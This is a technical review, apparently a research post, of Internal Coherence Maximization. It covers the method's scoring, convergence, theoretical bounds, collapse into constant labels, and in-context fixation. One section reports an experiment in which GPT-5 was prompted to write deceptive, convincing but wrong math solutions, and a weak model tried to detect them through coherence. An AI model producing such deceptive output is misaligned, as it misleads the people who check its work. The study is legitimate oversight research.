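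The fold version of ICM, which fine-tunes the model on its current labels, changes the parameters as well as the labels. In the Ising model, this would worsen the problem, because all-equal spins lead to a higher estimate of $\beta$, and a higher $\beta$ makes all-equal spins even easier to predict.

Chosen labels can still be correct, because a language model can also use the content of each item, whereas the spins in this example have no inputs. Suppose the labels of 20 items attract each other as before, and the correct label is +1 for ten items and −1 for the other ten. If the model assigns each correct label a probability of 88% from the item alone, the correct labeling scores −2.8 and the all +1 labeling scores −7.1. If that probability is 73%, the correct labeling scores −6.9 and the all +1 labeling scores −3.6. Which labeling scores higher therefore depends on how strong the evidence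 in each item is compared with the influence of the other labels.

### Joint probability and leave-one-out scores

One possible remedy is to score a labeling by its joint probability instead. Qiu and colleagues call the logarithm of this probability coherence. They compute it by predicting the labels one after another:

$$\mathcal{C}_\theta(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ D_{<i}\big)$$

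Here $D_{<i}$ contains the labeled items that come before item $i$. The model predicts the first label without any examples, the second from the first, and so on. Mutual predictability also uses the later items, $D_{>i}$, for every prediction. The difference between the two scores is

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{C}_\theta(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\Big[\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i},D_{>i}\big)-\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,D_{<i}\big)\Big]$$

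Qiu and colleagues argue that this difference is small when there are many items that depend only weakly on each other. After enough examples, the model has learned nearly everything it can from the labels about the next item, which they call informational saturation. Later examples then barely change the predictions, so the terms in the brackets are close to zero, and a labeling that maximizes one score should be close to one that maximizes the other.

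The toy model from the previous section, with 20 items and four possible rules, shows how far apart the scores can be before this happens.

| Labeling | Mutual predictability | Joint log probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0.0 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.0 | −5.6 | 4.6 |
| All True | −0.7 | −14.0 | 13.3 |
| Inverted truth | −4.5 | −18.3 | 13.8 |

The joint probability ranks the true labeling first. In the inverted labeling, each of the first ten or so labels has a probability of only about 0.2, because the predictor still gives more probability to the true labels. Once it has seen enough inverted labels, the probability rises to 0.8. The joint probability includes the early low probabilities and mutual predictability leaves them out, so the two scores differ by roughly the prior's penalty on the inverted rule.

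The true labeling loses this advantage as the dataset grows. A labeling is penalized only once for following an unlikely rule, but a more predictable rule gives it an advantage on every item. If the proportions stay the same, the exclamation-mark labeling overtakes the true labeling in joint probability at 27 items, and the all-True labeling overtakes it at 65. From 224 items on, the all-True labeling ranks first. With 2,000 items, close to the size of the datasets in the main ICM experiments, the joint log probability is about −446 for the true labeling, −107 for the exclamation-mark labeling and −34 for the all-True labeling. The saturation argument therefore holds for large datasets, where the two scores give the same ranking, but in the toy model both scores rank a wrong labeling first.

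In smaller datasets, or wherever the prior still matters, the choice of score can change the result. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) shows a related problem in masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Even if all these predictions are correct, multiplying them together can produce a different distribution from the one they came from.

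A version of its example with two labels shows why. Suppose both labels are True with probability 0.97, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.01. The labelings (True, False) and (False, False) are equally probable. But the second label is False with probability 0.5 if the first is False, and only 1/98 if the first is True. Multiplying the two leave-one-out predictions gives 0.25 for (False, False) and about 0.005 for (True, False), a ratio of 49 to 1. (False, False) scores higher because each False makes the other more likely, and the score leaves out how unlikely a False is to begin with.

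The Ising model has the same bias toward labels that support each other. The log joint probability includes the attraction between two spins once, whereas the log pseudo-likelihood includes it twice, once in the prediction of each spin. In the earlier example of 20 items with inputs, if the model gives each correct label a probability of 77% on its own, the correct labeling is about four times as probable as the all +1 labeling. But its mutual predictability is lower, −5.8 compared with −4.1.

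Philosophers have had a similar debate about reflective equilibrium, the process of revising general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Qiu and colleagues note that some worry the reasoning becomes circular if principles and judgments can each be used to support the other.

### Predictions that fit no joint distribution

So far, all the conditional probabilities have come from a single joint distribution, but a language model's predictions in ICM may not. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example of a contradiction, with two words that can each be yes or no. Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being yes, and the first word a 0.9 probability of being yes if the second word is yes. The probability that both are yes is then 0.81. But if the model also gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being yes, and the second word a 0.1 probability of being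 yes if the first word is yes, the probability that both are yes is 0.01.

Such conflicts are possible because a model can make more separate predictions than a joint distribution has free values, as *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) argues. A joint distribution over 20 True-or-False labels has about a million free values. There are about ten million leave-one-out predictions, one for each label and each setting of the other 19, and a model could in principle produce each of them from a separate prompt.

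The same paper points out that an ordinary next-word model doesn't have this problem as long as it reads in one direction, because its predictions then define exactly one distribution over texts. But ICM puts the item it is predicting at the end of the prompt, so the predictions for different items come from different texts, with the examples in different orders. These predictions aren't guaranteed to be consistent with any single distribution over the labels. Machine learning researchers call a set of separate conditional predictions like this a dependency network.

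When the predictions are compatible, a known formula recovers the joint distribution from them, up to a constant. Otherwise, one can only construct the joint distribution that comes closest to matching them, as *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models* (2024) explains.

When predictions are incompatible, relabeling one item at a time is also no longer guaranteed to stop. Suppose item 1 has a 0.9 probability of matching item 2, while item 2 has a 0.9 probability of differing from item 1. If both start as True, relabeling item 2 makes it False, and relabeling item 1 then makes both False. Item 2 next becomes True, then item 1 does, which restores the original labels. This cycle includes all four possible labelings, so there is no fixed point. All four have the same mutual predictability, about −2.4, so ICM would accept every change and keep cycling until it ran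 out of steps.

Drawing labels at random doesn't restore the guarantee. Qiu and colleagues prove that their random version converges, but the proof assumes that the order of the items doesn't affect a labeling's coherence. In the two-item example, the process has no joint distribution to converge to. If it updates the items in turn, the labels match 90% of the time just after it updates item 1 and differ 90% of the time just after it updates item 2, so the result depends on when the process stops.

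Qiu and colleagues respond that their algorithm needs only the conditional predictions, which exist whether or not they are compatible. They also expect order to matter less when the examples in a prompt are well mixed. The algorithm can run on incompatible predictions, and they may be right about order. But they also claim that it converges to high-quality answers regardless. Their theorem doesn't establish this for incompatible predictions, so only experiments can show which answers it reaches.

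A user can at least measure how much the order of the examples matters by computing the coherence of the same labeling with the examples in several orders. If the scores vary by more than the gap between two competing labelings, the order may determine which labeling scores higher.

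## The argument that coherent labels are true labels

ICM is for tasks where nobody can check the labels, so its users need some other reason to trust labels that predict each other well. That reason is an argument with four premises:

1. The base model represents the concept the user wants.
2. Labels that follow this concept are easy to predict from one another.
3. No other labeling is easier to predict.
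4. The search finds the labeling that is easiest to predict.

If all four premises are true, the search returns the right labels, except where the model's version of the concept is mistaken. But the search can also return the right labels when a premise is false. In the toy model, this can happen when the search starts near the correct labeling. High accuracy on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the argument as a whole.

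### Evidence for each premise

Base models seem to represent many familiar concepts, and larger models represent them better. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues found that ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. But a model has no information about a user's unstated taste, as in the test with poems about the sun.

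A model can represent a concept and still predict its labels poorly. Shrivastava and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model up to 16 GSM8K examples with golden labels, and its accuracy on other items reached only about 68%. If it did no better with all the other items in the prompt, the relabeling step would change roughly a third of the golden labels, so the golden labeling wouldn't be a fixed point. Consistency rules could correct only some of those changes.

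The weakest premise is that no other labeling is easier to predict than the true one, as the constant labelings on Alpaca showed. Wen and colleagues report that without the consistency rules, the best results were often as good as before, but results varied more because the search was more likely to end in a degenerate labeling. So the search can reach either a good or a bad labeling on the same data.

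ICM's search may also be unreliable. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM on the author-gender task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. With a slightly different prompt, the same model scored about 75% without any examples. Shrivastava's team had confirmed their settings with ICM's developers, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

A more careful search would help only partly. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes one for a related problem, deciding which of several labels apply to a text. For each label, the search picks the value that makes the whole pseudo-likelihood highest, rather than the likeliest value for that label alone. The score then never falls, but the search can still stop at a labeling that isn't the best one because no single change improves it. Each step also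 needs an extra model query for every label, and pilot runs were not promising.

### Coherence as description length

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why coherent labels should be accurate, which measures coherence by the joint probability of a labeling instead of mutual predictability. An efficient code needs $-\log_2 P$ bits to record a labeling with joint probability $P$, so the most coherent labeling has the shortest description. In the toy model with 2,000 items, the correct labeling takes about 644 bits and the all-True labeling about 49, compared with 2,000 bits for 2,000 coin flips.

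Statisticians often prefer rules with short descriptions because such rules are less likely to overfit. A complicated enough rule can fit any sample by memorizing it and then fail on new data. There are few simple rules, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a large sample by luck.

The theory assumes that someone has correct labels for $N$ randomly chosen items. Write $\alpha_{\text{train}}(D)$ for a labeling's accuracy on those items, $\alpha(D)$ for its accuracy on the whole dataset, and $L(D)$ for its description length in bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every labeling satisfies

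$$|\alpha(D)-\alpha_{\text{train}}(D)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2L(D)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This means that a labeled sample gives a more reliable estimate of a labeling's accuracy if the labeling is coherent, not that coherent labelings are accurate. In the toy model, with 1,000 correct labels and $\delta$ at 0.05, the all-True labeling's accuracy on the whole dataset is within 23 percentage points of its accuracy on the sample. Since it gets about half the sample right, its overall accuracy must be below about 73%. The bound shows that the all-True labeling is bad, but only because there are correct labels to compare it with. ICM has none, and the bound becomes infinite as $N$ goes to zero.

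Qiu and colleagues then choose the labeling with the highest training accuracy minus this bound, which penalizes long descriptions. In the toy model with 1,000 labels, the correct labeling scores 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20, while the all-True labeling scores 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.27. The correct labeling scores higher only from about 1,330 labels. But 1,000 labels are plenty to distinguish a labeling that gets them all right from one that gets half of them wrong, so the penalty is much too large here.

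The chosen labeling $\hat D$ comes with a guarantee that depends on the description length of the correct labeling, $D^*$:

$$\alpha(\hat D)\ge 1-\sqrt{\frac{4L(D^*)+2\log_2 e+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The right-hand side is above zero only if there are more than four correct labels for every bit in the description of $D^*$. For large datasets, if the labeled sample is as large as the dataset itself, this requires the model to give the correct labels a geometric mean probability above 0.84. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy would require a mean above 0.998.

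### Why a pretrained model should judge coherence

Any model can supply the probabilities that define coherence, and the main theorem concerns which one to use. Let $Q$ be the distribution that correct labelings come from and $P$ the prior, meaning the probabilities the chosen model gives to labelings. In simplified form, the theorem is

$$\alpha(\hat D)\ge \mathbb{E}_{D\sim Q}[\alpha(D)]-a-b\,\big(H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big)$$

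where $a$ and $b$ are positive and depend almost entirely on $N$ and $\delta$. The entropy $H(Q)$ is the average number of bits that the best possible code would need for labelings from $Q$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the number of extra bits needed because the code was built for $P$ instead. (The paper prints the entropy with the opposite sign, but this doesn't affect the choice of prior.) The bound is highest when $P$ is as close as possible to $Q$. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, because it has learned from the largest sample.

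They acknowledge that this result shows only that a pretrained prior maximizes a lower bound on accuracy, which is weaker than showing that it gives the highest accuracy. They point out that one could subtract something from any valid lower bound and call a method optimal for the resulting bound. Even a tight bound describes the worst case, and another method could do better on typical problems. They haven't compared coherence with other ways of preventing overfitting, such as penalizing uncertain outputs or keeping a model close to a reference model.

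The theorem also requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the description length. In the toy model, this means a failure probability far below 1 in $2^{644}$. For the bound to stay above zero with a failure probability that small, $N$ would have to be well above 1,288.

The larger difficulty is what $Q$ means. Pre-training brings a model close to the distribution of what people write, and the theorem measures accuracy against the distribution that produced the data. If people often write something false, a prior that fits their writing perfectly will treat the falsehood as correct.

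### How many unlabeled items to use

ICM maximizes coherence alone, without a term for accuracy on labeled items. Qiu and colleagues explain why this might still work with an identity from probability theory. Call the correct examples from the model's training "old" and the labels under search "new":

$$\log P(\text{new}\mid\text{old})+\log P(\text{old})=\log P(\text{new})+\log P(\text{old}\mid\text{new})$$

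The search maximizes the first term and the second is fixed, so the search also maximizes the right-hand side. That side is larger when the new labels fit together and predict the old examples, so in this sense the old examples still act as supervision.

The balance between these two rewards depends on the number of new items. The paper conjectures that maximizing coherence gives the same result as the penalized objective when

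$$n_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\ell_{\text{old}}^2}{\ell_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot n_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{old}}$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ are the average numbers of bits per old and new label, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the old examples. With 0.4 bits per old label, 0.5 bits per new label and a 20% error rate, the recommended ratio is two unlabeled items for every labeled one. Qiu and colleagues' argument for the formula is heuristic and assumes, among other things, that total training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors.

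For a base model, the old examples are whatever parts of its training text bear on the task, and nobody knows how many there are. The paper suggests trying different numbers of new items and keeping the number that works best, but that requires a way to measure accuracy. It also warns that new items on a narrow topic can easily outnumber the relevant old examples, and that there is then no limit on how much accuracy can suffer. Adding items also favors the wrong labelings in the toy model.

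### Coherent falsehoods

One objection is that falsehoods can be coherent too. The parts of a conspiracy theory, for example, may support each other very well. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model has learned a great deal from its training data before the search starts, so most coherent falsehoods contradict something it has learned and get a low score. They expect stronger reasoning to help by exposing contradictions that are hard to spot. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

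They also say that, for the method to succeed, the true labeling must be more coherent than the average labeling drawn from the prior, though the truth doesn't have to be the most likely answer to every question. Otherwise, they say, the search may settle on labels that are coherent but false.

The toy model meets this condition and still fails. With 2,000 items, a labeling drawn from the prior has an average joint log probability of about −995, because about a fifth of its labels usually break the rule that generated them. The correct labeling scores −446, far better than average, but the all-True labeling scores −34. A perfect search ends at the correct labeling only if it scores higher than every other labeling, which is a much stricter requirement than scoring above average.

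Better reasoning helps only if the model treats the labels as judgments of truth. If it infers that they follow something else, such as punctuation or political leaning, it has no contradiction to find. This probably explains some of the results on political statements in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

Qiu and colleagues also appeal to history, arguing that defenses of slavery eventually proved incoherent with new ideas such as universal human rights. But those ideas came from outside the original set of beliefs. ICM searches over a fixed set of items with a fixed model, so it will not correct a falsehood that fits both.

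One of their own experiments shows how far coherence can move answers from where they started. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 science questions and 4 emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the model rewrote its answers, using the other answers as examples. The emotional answers barely changed, but the science answers drifted toward their style, even though there were three times as many science answers. An answer about photosynthesis came to include "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The experiment measured style, not correctness, and the researchers call the setup lightly cherry-picked and report less consistent results in two others. Still, the model's prior knowledge of how people explain photosynthesis did not prevent the drift.

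### Honest and deceptive solutions

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence can reveal deception that a weak model cannot detect directly. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a set of hard applied mathematics problems. It also wrote deceptive solutions when prompted to make them incorrect but convincing. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that could not follow the mathematics.

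When the judge scored each solution separately, the deceptive ones got higher probabilities. The researchers then measured how much the solutions in a group help to predict each other:

$$\text{PMI}=\log P(s_1,\dots,s_k)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(s_i)$$

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, called pointwise mutual information. The proposed explanation is that a deceptive solution must leave out true statements that would expose the deception, so it fits poorly with other solutions on the same topic.

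This supports the premise that true answers predict each other well, but it doesn't show that a search for coherence would choose them. Coherence is only the first term of the formula, while PMI also subtracts the individual log probabilities, which were higher for the deceptive solutions. Suppose the individual log probabilities add up to −1,000 for a group of honest solutions and −900 for a group of deceptive ones, with PMIs of 100 and 50. The deceptive group then has the higher coherence, −850 against −900, despite its lower PMI.

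The deception was also an easy kind, since GPT-5 was told to produce it. The researchers say it is unclear whether the method would catch deception that arises naturally or from adversarial training. The experiment also can't establish their claim that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. Errors invented separately for each problem have little in common, but applying the same mistaken method to all five problems might make each solution very easy to predict from the others.

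A third experiment compared three kinds of Qwen3 model as priors: base models, chat models trained on human preferences, and reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. The researchers used each one to measure the coherence of answers that eight other AI models had given to open-ended research questions. They then checked whether the AI models with more coherent answers also ranked higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. With larger judging models, this agreement improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models.

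That order fits the theory, because preference training moves a model away from the distribution of its training text. But LMArena rankings reflect what people like, which is only loosely related to truth. Each correlation is also calculated from only eight data points, so it would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

### Coherence when accuracy is equal

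ICM's labels work better as examples than randomly perturbed labels of the same accuracy, so something besides accuracy makes them useful. Wen and colleagues tested this only with examples in a prompt, not with fine-tuning.

Mahbub and colleagues ran the larger test, with six models and four datasets. The perturbed labels did worse in 23 of the 24 cases. In the remaining case, the smallest model was close to chance whatever examples it was given.

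The size of the effect is less certain. On the international surveys, the paper's text gives a gap of about eight points, but its fold-by-fold results show less than five. Those results are 67.0% with the perturbed labels and 63.9% with no examples, so on those figures accurate but less coherent labels still help.

Neither comparison shows that the pattern in ICM's labels is the right one. A stricter test would compare ICM's labels with equally accurate labels that consistently follow a different concept.

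Mahbub and colleagues also found that less coherent labels taught the model more about what people in three countries think. For these countries, where ICM did worst, they fixed four labels per country at the answers people had given, choosing questions where ICM's label was hardest to predict. They then ran the search again. Accuracy on other questions improved for all three countries, rising by more than 30 points to 70% for Nigeria, but coherence fell each time.

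Moral judgments are another test of whether base models represent the right concept. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to about 2,000 everyday moral claims from Norm Bank. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models. For three of the four, fine-tuning on these labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones. Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied by type of question. With the smallest Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

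The study includes no perturbed labels of equal accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of coherence from that of accuracy. Its benchmarks also record what people judge to be right, and pre-training text contains plenty of information about that.

One of its results, an apparent reduction in bias, could come from the search drifting toward labeling everything True. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay. ICM made errors on 4.1% of them, compared with about 12% for base models without examples. An error here seems to mean failing to affirm a right. If so, labeling every statement True would give a perfect score.

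### How well simpler methods do

If the argument explained ICM's success, methods that don't search for coherent labels should do clearly worse. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by trying ICM's simpler components separately and in combination, without computing mutual predictability.

The simplest component is a prompt containing a few randomly labeled examples. On Alpaca, one such example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with golden examples. Four raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Part of the problem was that the original prompt ended in a space. Llama models rarely encounter a space followed by a separate word, so they predicted a number instead of True or False. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with randomly labeled ones.

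The method also uses consistency between labels. The researchers had the model label each item without examples, corrected the labels that broke a consistency rule, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

Bootstrapping, which uses one round's predictions as the next round's examples, closed much of the remaining gap. After two rounds, further rounds added at most one or two points. On the author-gender task, the model did worse with randomly labeled examples than with no examples, but after one round of bootstrapping it did as well as with golden examples. Using only the most confident predictions as examples helped on TruthfulQA in the first round, but little after that.

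Random labels and a single round of corrections account for most of the gain on some benchmarks. Neither involves a search for the most coherent labeling, although Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly. We can therefore learn little from ICM's results on those benchmarks about whether the true labeling is the most predictable one or whether the search can find it. The same doubt applies to an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, in which repeated resampling raised a small Llama model's accuracy on new GSM8K problems from about 30% to about 40%. They did not compare this with the accuracy from examples that had random answers.

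Matching the performance of golden labels may also be easy when there are few of them. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many training items as ICM's main experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full training sets, golden labels gained about 10 points. The simpler methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy when the model kept relabeling the data during training. Generating the labels once prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. From a small set of golden labels, the model may mainly learn what the task is, which it can also learn from its own labels, while a large set can correct its mistakes. Nobody has reported ICM's results at the larger size, where the original algorithm would take too much compute.

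All these benchmarks are also unusually favorable. They have roughly equal numbers of True and False items, an objective answer for each item, and no common feature more salient than the truth. In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested techniques on datasets without these advantages and found that none performed reliably well.

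## Constant and majority-class labels

In the toy model, labeling every item True got the highest score of all possible labelings. Real language models can also predict identical labels very easily. A constant labeling is wrong if the items' true labels are mixed. Even when nearly all the items share one true label, a constant labeling is nearly correct but may miss the few items the user is looking for.

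### Why uniform labels are easy to continue

Consider a predictor that can't read the items and only counts labels. If $k$ of the $m$ labels so far are True, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the next label a probability of $(k+1)/(m+2)$ of being True. After eight True labels out of eight, that is 90%. If all $n$ items in a dataset have the label True, each label gets a probability of $n/(n+1)$ given the others, and the mutual predictability of the labeling is

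$$n\ln\frac{n}{n+1}\approx -1$$

The constant labeling's total stays close to −1 however large the dataset is. With 2,000 items, the correct labeling would need an average probability of about 0.9995 per label to match it. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the total is about −211. So the constant labeling can score far higher even if the model doesn't use the content of the items.

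Attention heads copy the labels of similar examples, which also favors frequent labels. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) argue in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* that a label gets more total attention if it appears at more positions. When they removed an example labeled "foo" from each prompt, total attention fell on "foo" labels and rose on "bar" labels.

Suppose, with made-up weights, that an example of the new item's own class gets three times as much attention as any other. With four correctly labeled examples of each class, the right label gets 12/16 (75%) of the attention. With one example of the item's class and seven of the other, it gets 30%. With eight of the other class, it gets none, because no example has the right label to copy. An all-True labeling has the same effect even though its prompt includes false claims, because those claims are also labeled True and it doesn't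 matter which examples the heads attend to.

### In-context fixation

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, measured how strongly identical labels affect six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model read a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and answered dog or cat. Each prompt had eight labeled examples. In one condition, all eight were labeled cat and the test item described a dog. In the control condition, the labels were balanced. The table shows how often the models gave dog a higher probability than cat when dog was correct.

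| Model | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Several of the smaller models had accuracy close to 50% even with balanced labels, and their results differed widely between runs. They show that the examples can change a model's answers, but not that the examples made a reliable model unreliable. The result for Qwen3-8B is much clearer. Its accuracy was 86% with balanced labels, with little variation, and fell to zero with identical labels.

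The effect also appeared in tasks about sentiment, temperature and size. Across three models and four tasks, accuracy was 64 to 100 percentage points lower with identical labels than with balanced ones. When there were four possible labels instead of two, identical labels reduced accuracy from 78–92% to zero. Liu tested only one model, Pythia-1B, with sixteen examples, and they didn't help.

Even a few dissenting labels can strongly affect accuracy. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dog items right. A single correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the test item, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

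ICM usually starts from eight random labels. The chance that all eight are the same is 1 in 128, and the chance that at least seven are the same is about 7%. An unlucky start could therefore explain an occasional collapse, but not one that happens in almost every run.

Liu also tried nonsense labels. When all eight examples had the label "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, those five words together got 42% to 67%, and "dog" got less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of the allowed answers, but this is too strong for ordinary words. In the version with four animals, Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" about 35% of the probability, and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%, when the examples used only the other three labels. A model can therefore still predict a missing label if the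 other labels vary, which suggests that much of the harm comes from giving every example the same label.

### What happens inside the model

To find where the effect arises, Liu used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. For each test item, Liu ran Pythia-1B on the all-cat prompt and a balanced prompt, then copied the attention output of three of the model's 16 layers from the balanced run into the all-cat run. This raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the same as the 0.443 in the balanced run. Copying the outputs of four of the model's 128 attention heads recovered about 88% of the difference.

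These heads seem to be part of the ordinary machinery for copying labels, not a separate faulty circuit, and other heads can do the same job. When Liu switched off heads that strongly promoted the repeated label, the model still answered "cat", and its accuracy with balanced examples got worse.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu also converted the values in the middle layers into word predictions. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, these favored the correct answer nearly 100% of the time, even with the all-cat prompt. By layer 14, the rate had dropped to zero with that prompt and to 49% with balanced examples. The model can therefore contain the right answer and still output the repeated label.

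Liu takes this as evidence that in-context learning is not a form of Bayesian inference, because such inference wouldn't compute the correct answer and then discard it. But a Bayesian predictor given eight identical labels should also assign a high probability to the same label for the next item, whatever the item describes. It could represent what the item is and separately infer that the labels don't depend on it. The results with mixed nonsense labels are harder to explain this way only if its prior favors ordinary words as answers.

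### How much remains after calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed contextual calibration, which measures the model's preference for a label and corrects later predictions for it. The method replaces the test item with meaningless text, such as "N/A", and records how the model labels it. Any preference that shows up must come from the prompt or the label words.

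Liu tested calibration with Pythia-1B on three tasks. When all the examples had the same label, calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on arithmetic and from 0% to 60% on dogs and cats, but accuracy stayed at 0% on negation. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points on dogs and cats to fixation, which assumes that the model would otherwise score 100%. With balanced examples, it scored 56% in the main experiment and about 80% in another, so the remaining effect is between zero and about 20 points.

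The accuracies after calibration also need some caution. If they count only items whose correct label is missing from the prompt, as in the main experiment, an overcorrection that reversed every answer would also score 100%.

### Earlier findings on label bias

Researchers had documented weaker forms of this bias for years. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favored answers that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in the model's training text. Position could outweigh frequency, as when GPT-3 saw three positive examples followed by a negative one and labeled nearly 90% of the test items negative.

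Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy. This fits with fixation because random labels still show the model both possible answers in roughly equal numbers. Accuracy usually falls much more when one of the labels is missing from the prompt than when the labels don't match the items.

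The evidence on moderate imbalance is mixed. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama-2 and Mistral models with sets of eight examples and found that on most tasks imbalance had only a minor effect unless it was extreme. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read medical images and found that their diagnoses of malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs increased nearly linearly with the share of positive examples.

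### Collapse with balanced examples

A model can also give every item the same label even when its examples are balanced. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, distinguish biases that come from the examples, from the label words themselves and from the kind of text in the task. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested the influence of the label words using 20 pairs of them and five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two were ordinary next-word models, and three were diffusion models, which fill in hidden words over several passes.

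All five models answered "circle" almost every time when the labels were "circle" and "square", but used both labels about equally when they were "strong" and "weak". Results were mixed with ICM's own labels, "true" and "false". With eight examples in alternating order, Llama-3 answered "true" for 88% of the items and Qwen3.5 for 58%, while the diffusion models ranged from 0% to 96%.

Adding a single example also changed Llama-3's answers. With ten or more examples whose labels alternated between "true" and "false", it answered "true" for 79% to 91% of items when the number of examples was even and 28% to 44% when it was odd. The last label was "false" when the number was even, so the model may have been continuing the alternation instead of judging the items. Llama-3 was a chat model, so its exact figures may not apply to the base models that ICM uses.

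On a balanced test set, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, as does one that guesses. Guo and Yuan therefore also looked at how often the model chose each label. The same check would help with ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM on Alpaca, accuracy ended at about 46%. This could mean that nearly all the labels were the same or that right and wrong labels were mixed, and the share of True labels would show which.

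Guo and Yuan tested corrections on 45 cases of collapse. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average score of all the test items, restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In those 36 cases, the model still scored the items differently, but a constant preference for one label hid the differences. A search that keeps only the more likely label for each item discards these differences. Batch calibration can recover them, but because it subtracts the average, it tends to assign both labels even when nearly all the items belong to one.

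### Removing ICM's consistency rules

Wen and colleagues ran ICM without its consistency rules on TruthfulQA and Alpaca. Constant labelings were rare on TruthfulQA, and results were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with a constant labeling. They don't establish why the results differ, so the following explanations are conjectures.

One possible explanation is that the model is more confident about truth than about which reply is better. After training on ICM's labels, accuracy was about 91% on TruthfulQA and 68% on Alpaca. If these figures roughly estimate the probability the model gives a good label, a constant labeling scores higher than a good one on Alpaca when the model gives its labels an average probability above 0.68, compared with 0.91 on TruthfulQA.

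The model may also learn less from the examples on Alpaca, where Shrivastava and colleagues found that random labels in a prompt worked about as well as golden ones. If so, correct labels do little to help the model predict other correct labels, but identical labels can still make each other easier to predict. On TruthfulQA, accuracy kept improving as the labels in the prompt got better.

A third possibility is that contradictions are easier to notice on TruthfulQA, which has several short answers to each question. A prompt that labels all of them True may look obviously wrong, and Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that this could lower the score of an all-True labeling. They give the example of a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, where the proposed answers plainly conflict. Alpaca's claims can conflict too, if the same two replies appear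 in both orders, but the model would have to match long passages that may be far apart in the prompt. This explains a low score for all-True labelings better than for all-False ones, since several wrong answers can all be False without conflict.

Comparing the scores of the golden labels and both constant labelings would show whether the objective or the search is at fault on Alpaca.

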